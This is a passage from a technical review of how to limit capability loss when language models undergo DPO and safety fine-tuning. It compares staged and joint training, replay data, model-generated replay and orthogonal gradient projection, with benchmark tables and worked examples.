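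Mixed pairs help by showing the model typical mistakes, but they need careful construction. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, training on randomly paired solutions lowered MATH scores even though every pair was about mathematics.

### Why a later stage can undo an earlier one

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, proved that separate stages can leave a model permanently worse than joint training. Their proof constructs a model with a single weight θ, one preference pair and one supervised example:

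$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\log\big(1+e^{\theta/2+5}\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=\log\big(1+e^{-\theta/2}\big)$$

The DPO loss falls as θ decreases, and the SFT loss falls as θ increases. With equal weights, the best compromise is θ = −5, where each loss is 2.58. If a developer runs DPO first and then SFT for the same number of steps, DPO lowers θ far below −5, and SFT then raises it past −5 to 0 or above. At θ = 0, the DPO loss is 5.01 and the SFT loss is 0.69, for an average of 2.85. More steps in each stage don't help, because the second stage always has enough steps to overshoot. The reverse order ends equally far from −5 on the other side.

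The theorem shows only that such datasets exist. Fernando and colleagues deliberately chose two examples that conflict. If one model could satisfy both losses, training in separate stages might do no harm. Refusals and mathematics solutions don't obviously conflict, since their prompts differ, so the proof shows how forgetting can happen but not how much to expect.

### Alternating between the losses

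Computing both losses at every step takes more time and memory. Fernando and colleagues therefore propose two algorithms that update the model on one loss at a time.

At each step, ALRIGHT takes a DPO step with probability λ and an SFT step otherwise, so on average it follows the gradient of the joint loss. After *T* steps, the gap to the best joint loss provably shrinks in proportion to log(*T*)/√*T*, assuming that the model's logits are linear in its trainable weights. This assumption holds if only the output layer is trained.

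At each step, MAXRIGHT trains on whichever loss has the larger weighted gap from its best value. The developer first trains on each loss alone to estimate that value. Suppose λ is 0.5, the DPO loss is 0.50 with a best value of 0.30, and the SFT loss is 1.40 with a best value of 1.10. The weighted gaps are 0.10 and 0.15, so the next step uses SFT. To save time, the algorithm can compare the losses every *k* steps and reuse older values in between. On the small model Pythia-1B, comparing them at every step kept the balance close to the target but slowed training, while comparing them every 1,000 steps made the model swing between the two losses.

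The main test trained Llama-3-8B with LoRA on preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, and used general instructions with GPT-4 answers for SFT. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4-Turbo preferred the model's reply to one from the preference dataset. "Mixed" means computing both losses at every step.

| Method | MMLU, 25% DPO | MMLU, 50% DPO | MMLU, 75% DPO | Win rate, 25% DPO | Win rate, 50% DPO | Win rate, 75% DPO |
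|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stages | 73.2% | 72.8% | 72.7% | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% |
| Mixed | 73.5% | 73.4% | 72.3% | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7% | 72.7% | 75.5% | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4% | 73.4% | 74.2% | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% |

Joint training clearly raised the win rate, by 19 to 31 points over separate stages. On MMLU, each of the paper's algorithms scored below separate stages at one of the three settings, although the paper reports that they consistently beat the baselines. ALRIGHT's scores fall and then rise as the DPO share increases, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the mixture.

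These results provide little evidence about capability loss from DPO. The paper defines separate stages as DPO followed by SFT, so the low win rates mainly show SFT eroding what the model learned from DPO. The comparison also has no MMLU score for the untrained model and no mathematics test.

On Llama-3-8B, computing both losses at every step took up to 58% longer than training in separate stages, while the alternating algorithms added little time. A simpler way to avoid much of the extra memory use is to compute the two gradients one after the other and add them before the update.

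### A joint objective in a large model

*Thomson* describes a much larger use of DPO with a supervised component. The developers, at Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London, used it instead of a separate SFT stage because of the forgetting under plain SFT described earlier. They set the proportions of their post-training data by Bayesian optimisation, an automated search that uses the results of earlier mixtures to choose the next one to try.

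The table compares the finished models with the open Qwen models they started from.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Reasoning | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 94.9% | 43.9% | 66.6% | 85.6% |
| Thomson, large | 94.0% | 39.9% | 68.4% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 87.5% | 39.8% | 61.5% | 85.6% |
| Thomson, small | 86.7% | 37.4% | 61.5% | 86.1% |

Mathematics scores fell by less than a point for both model sizes, but coding scores fell by 4.0 and 2.4 points. The claim of "almost completely eliminating the forgetting problem" therefore fits mathematics better than code. The scores also reflect the whole pipeline, including further pretraining and reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from them what the joint objective contributed.

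The project's value training more closely resembles safety tuning. The developers retrained both Qwen models to follow different values and released them as Snowdon. Coding scores fell to 40.9% in the large model and 35.6% in the small one, while mathematics scores rose by about half a point in each. Value training can therefore reduce coding skill without visibly reducing mathematical skill, and a developer who adds only mathematics data might miss that loss.

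### General preference pairs as replay

*Style-Debiased DPO* mixed general pairs into a preference-training stage that taught new facts. The general pairs came from a public dataset of human preferences between helpful replies and used the ordinary DPO loss. The pairs that taught new facts used a modified loss, which reverses a pair when the rejected answer is factually correct and differs from the chosen one only in style.

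In the paper's first experiment, on questions about stories, 43,835 of the 96,417 training pairs were replay, or 45%. The second experiment, on facts that change over time, used the same number of replay pairs with 387,287 new ones, so the share was about 10%. The paper describes half the training data as replay, which is roughly true only of the first experiment.

The preference stage lowered the Llama models' average score across six benchmarks by 0.8 points in the first experiment and 1.3 in the second, and their GSM8K scores changed more than the average.

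| Experiment and model | Replay share | MMLU before and after preference stage | GSM8K before and after preference stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Llama-3-8B | 45% | 61.4% → 61.2% | 53.1% → 51.1% |
| Dated facts, Llama-3.1-8B | about 10% | 63.8% → 62.9% | 51.8% → 47.4% |
| Dated facts, Qwen3-8B | about 10% | 71.9% → 72.4% | 80.6% → 80.9% |
| Dated facts, Gemma4-E2B | about 10% | 52.8% → 49.8% | 49.5% → 44.9% |

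The GSM8K drops of 4.4 and 4.6 points are both more than two standard errors, even if the scores are independent. Qwen lost nothing with the same smaller replay share, which suggests that the share did not cause the drops. Ordinary DPO with the same replay left Gemma's GSM8K score at 49.5%, so Gemma's drop came from the modified loss function. In the paper, capability loss followed how far a model had moved, not how many tokens it had trained on.

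Every run included replay, so its contribution is unknown, as the paper acknowledges. Replay did not prevent a loss of arithmetic ability before the preference stage. When the Llama models trained on documents containing the new facts, with a replay ratio of 0.1, their GSM8K scores fell by 22 and 25 points.

### Replay written by the original model

Published solutions can pull a model towards an unfamiliar style, as the mathematics solutions from Gemini did in Lin and Han's experiments. A developer can avoid this by having the model write its own replay data before training. If the original model writes the solutions, the average supervised loss on a prompt *x′* is

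$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]=H(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The entropy *H* measures how varied the original model's answers are, and it stays fixed during training. Training can change only the KL divergence, which is zero at the start. On average, this replay therefore doesn't move the model until other data makes it drift, and then it pulls the model back. In effect, it extends the comparison with the reference model to mathematics prompts, which DPO on safety pairs doesn't do. The equality holds only for unselected samples. Keeping only correct or high-scoring answers also pushes the model towards those answers, which may be welcome when they are correct.

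In *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, Drayson (2026) used this kind of data to adapt NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super to Welsh, British culture and computer terminal tasks. Training used SFT with LoRA, not DPO. The original model answered a set of chat prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. These answers, together with some of the model's original training data, made up 22% of the 116,000 training examples.

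GSM8K accuracy rose from 93.6% before training to 94.0% after, a difference of six problems. IFEval stayed at 90.2% with reasoning on and rose from 79.9% to 81.0% with it off. The large model had no comparison run without replay, but a 4-billion-parameter version did. The table shows the smaller model's scores with reasoning on.

| 4B model | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.7% | 85.8% |
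| Trained without the model's own answers | 86.1% | 81.7% |
| Trained with them | 88.2% | 81.1% |

Replay recovered most of the loss on IFEval but none of the loss on GSM8K. Replay may protect only the skills it contains, since the prompts were about chat and instruction following. However, with reasoning off, a 4B model trained with replay fell from 83.7% to 80.0% on IFEval and rose from 84.1% to 85.0% on GSM8K. Drayson also changed the learning rate and other settings between runs, and warns against reading them as controlled comparisons.

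### Removing updates that affect other skills

Capability data can also restrict the safety updates without serving as training data itself. Sun and colleagues do this with orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA). The algorithm has four steps:

1. Every *K* training steps, compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch from each capability dataset.
2. Convert these gradients into perpendicular directions of length one, *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub> and so on, leaving out any that nearly repeat an earlier one.
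3. At every training step, compute the safety gradient *g* and subtract its component along each direction.
4. Update the model with what remains:

$$\tilde g=g-\sum_j (g\cdot u_j)\,u_j,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\tilde g$$

Suppose a model has two weights, the safety gradient is (3, 4), and the capability gradient points along (1, 0). The algorithm removes (3, 0) from the safety gradient and updates the model with (0, 4). This update is perpendicular to the capability gradient, so a small step barely changes the capability loss.

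This protection covers only the chosen datasets, weakens with larger steps, and depends on directions that may be a few steps out of date. An optimiser such as AdamW, which rescales each weight's step, would also make the final step not exactly perpendicular to those directions. Because the projection removes all overlap, it also removes any capability improvement that a safety step would have brought.

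### Projection compared with replay

Sun and colleagues tested OGPSA on the same 10,000 safety pairs that lowered Llama's MMLU score by 4.9 points. They took the capability directions from 200 examples about helpfulness and 200 about truthfulness, and refreshed them every five steps. For comparison, they mixed 10,000 general pairs from UltraFeedback into the safety pairs in another run.

In the table, the jailbreak resistance score measures how well the model withstands two kinds of attack, and the next column gives the share of toxic requests it refused.

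| Model | Training | Jailbreak resistance | Toxic requests refused | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 56.6% | 15.8% | 71.1% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO | 97.7% | 42.8% | 66.2% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO with replay | 57.3% | 15.4% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO with OGPSA | 85.9% | 38.4% | 71.6% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 44.8% | 16.0% | 73.5% | 64.3% |
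| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DPO | 63.6% | 41.4% | 73.4% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DPO with replay | 46.9% | 21.0% | 73.2% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DPO with OGPSA | 72.6% | 49.4% | 72.8% | 63.4% |

Replay preserved Llama's capabilities but cancelled almost all the safety gain from training. On XSTest, another set of harmful prompts, the refusal rate fell from 88.5% before training to 63.0% after training with replay. OGPSA recovered all of the MMLU score and nearly as much of the IFEval score as replay did, while keeping most of the safety gain.

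Training with replay used just as many safety pairs, so a shortage of them doesn't explain the result. The two datasets probably trained opposite behaviours, because the safety pairs favour refusals over long unsafe replies, while UltraFeedback's chosen responses are highly rated answers to all kinds of requests. Pairs of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions might interfere less, because they don't reward answering in general, but this experiment didn't include them.

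The comparison also puts replay at a disadvantage. Sun and colleagues tested OGPSA with several refresh rates and capability dataset sizes, but they tried replay at only one ratio, with one general pair for each safety pair. A smaller share of general pairs might have kept more of the safety gain. A fair test would vary that share and compare models at equal jailbreak resistance.

OGPSA made Qwen safer than plain DPO did. The theory gives no reason to expect this, because the projection only removes part of each safety step.

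The choice of capability data matters for OGPSA too. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, plain DPO lowered Qwen's score from 3.3% to 1.6%. DPO with OGPSA gave 1.9% using only the helpfulness direction and 3.2% using only the truthfulness direction. Neither direction came from mathematics data. Qwen's GSM8K score was 91.2% after DPO with OGPSA and 90.7% after plain DPO, a difference of six problems. The comparison leaves out the untuned model. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether OGPSA prevents a loss in arithmetic.

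### How much to mix in, and what it costs

A mixing ratio can differ greatly depending on whether it counts examples or tokens. In Drayson's data, replay was 22% of the examples but about 10% of the tokens, because the terminal tasks were long. In safety mixtures, general data takes up a larger share of the tokens than of the examples, because refusals are short. The safety data in Sun and colleagues' SFT runs contained 4.0 million tokens, and adding an equal number of general examples raised the total to 25.2 million. Refusals were therefore half the examples but only 16% of the tokens. A supervised loss averaged over tokens would give them only 16% of the weight, so general data could drown out the safety signal even in a one-to-one mixture.

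In the same runs, training took 1 hour 49 minutes on safety data alone, 4 hours 5 minutes with replay, and 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA. OGPSA also has to store a direction as large as the model for each capability. For a model with 8 billion weights, each direction takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

A developer can start with a small share of replay data and raise that share while keeping the number of safety pairs fixed. Broad general data is a poor default, since Thede and colleagues found that it didn't consistently reduce forgetting. It makes more sense to use examples of the skills that declined in a run without replay, and to generate those examples with the original model where its answers are good enough.

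### Contamination and extra practice

Adding mathematics data makes mathematics benchmarks harder to interpret, most clearly because test questions can appear in the training data. *Style-Debiased DPO* reports a check for this in its experiment on dated facts: 1,228 of 35,276 test questions matched a training question word for word, and removing them changed overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Exact matching misses reworded questions, so a developer should also search for close matches.

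Even legitimate training data can make a benchmark score misleading. Solutions from GSM8K's training set teach the model the benchmark's answer format as well as arithmetic, so the score can rise because the scoring program extracts more of the model's answers, even if its arithmetic has not improved.

Adding capability data can also hide a loss that safety training still causes. Suppose a model scores 80% on GSM8K before training, 76% after training on safety pairs, and 81% after training on safety pairs with mathematics data. If training on the same mathematics data without the safety pairs would have given 85%, the safety pairs still lower the score by 4 points. To measure this loss, a developer needs a control run on the capability data alone and at least one mathematics test whose problems come from a different source than the training data.
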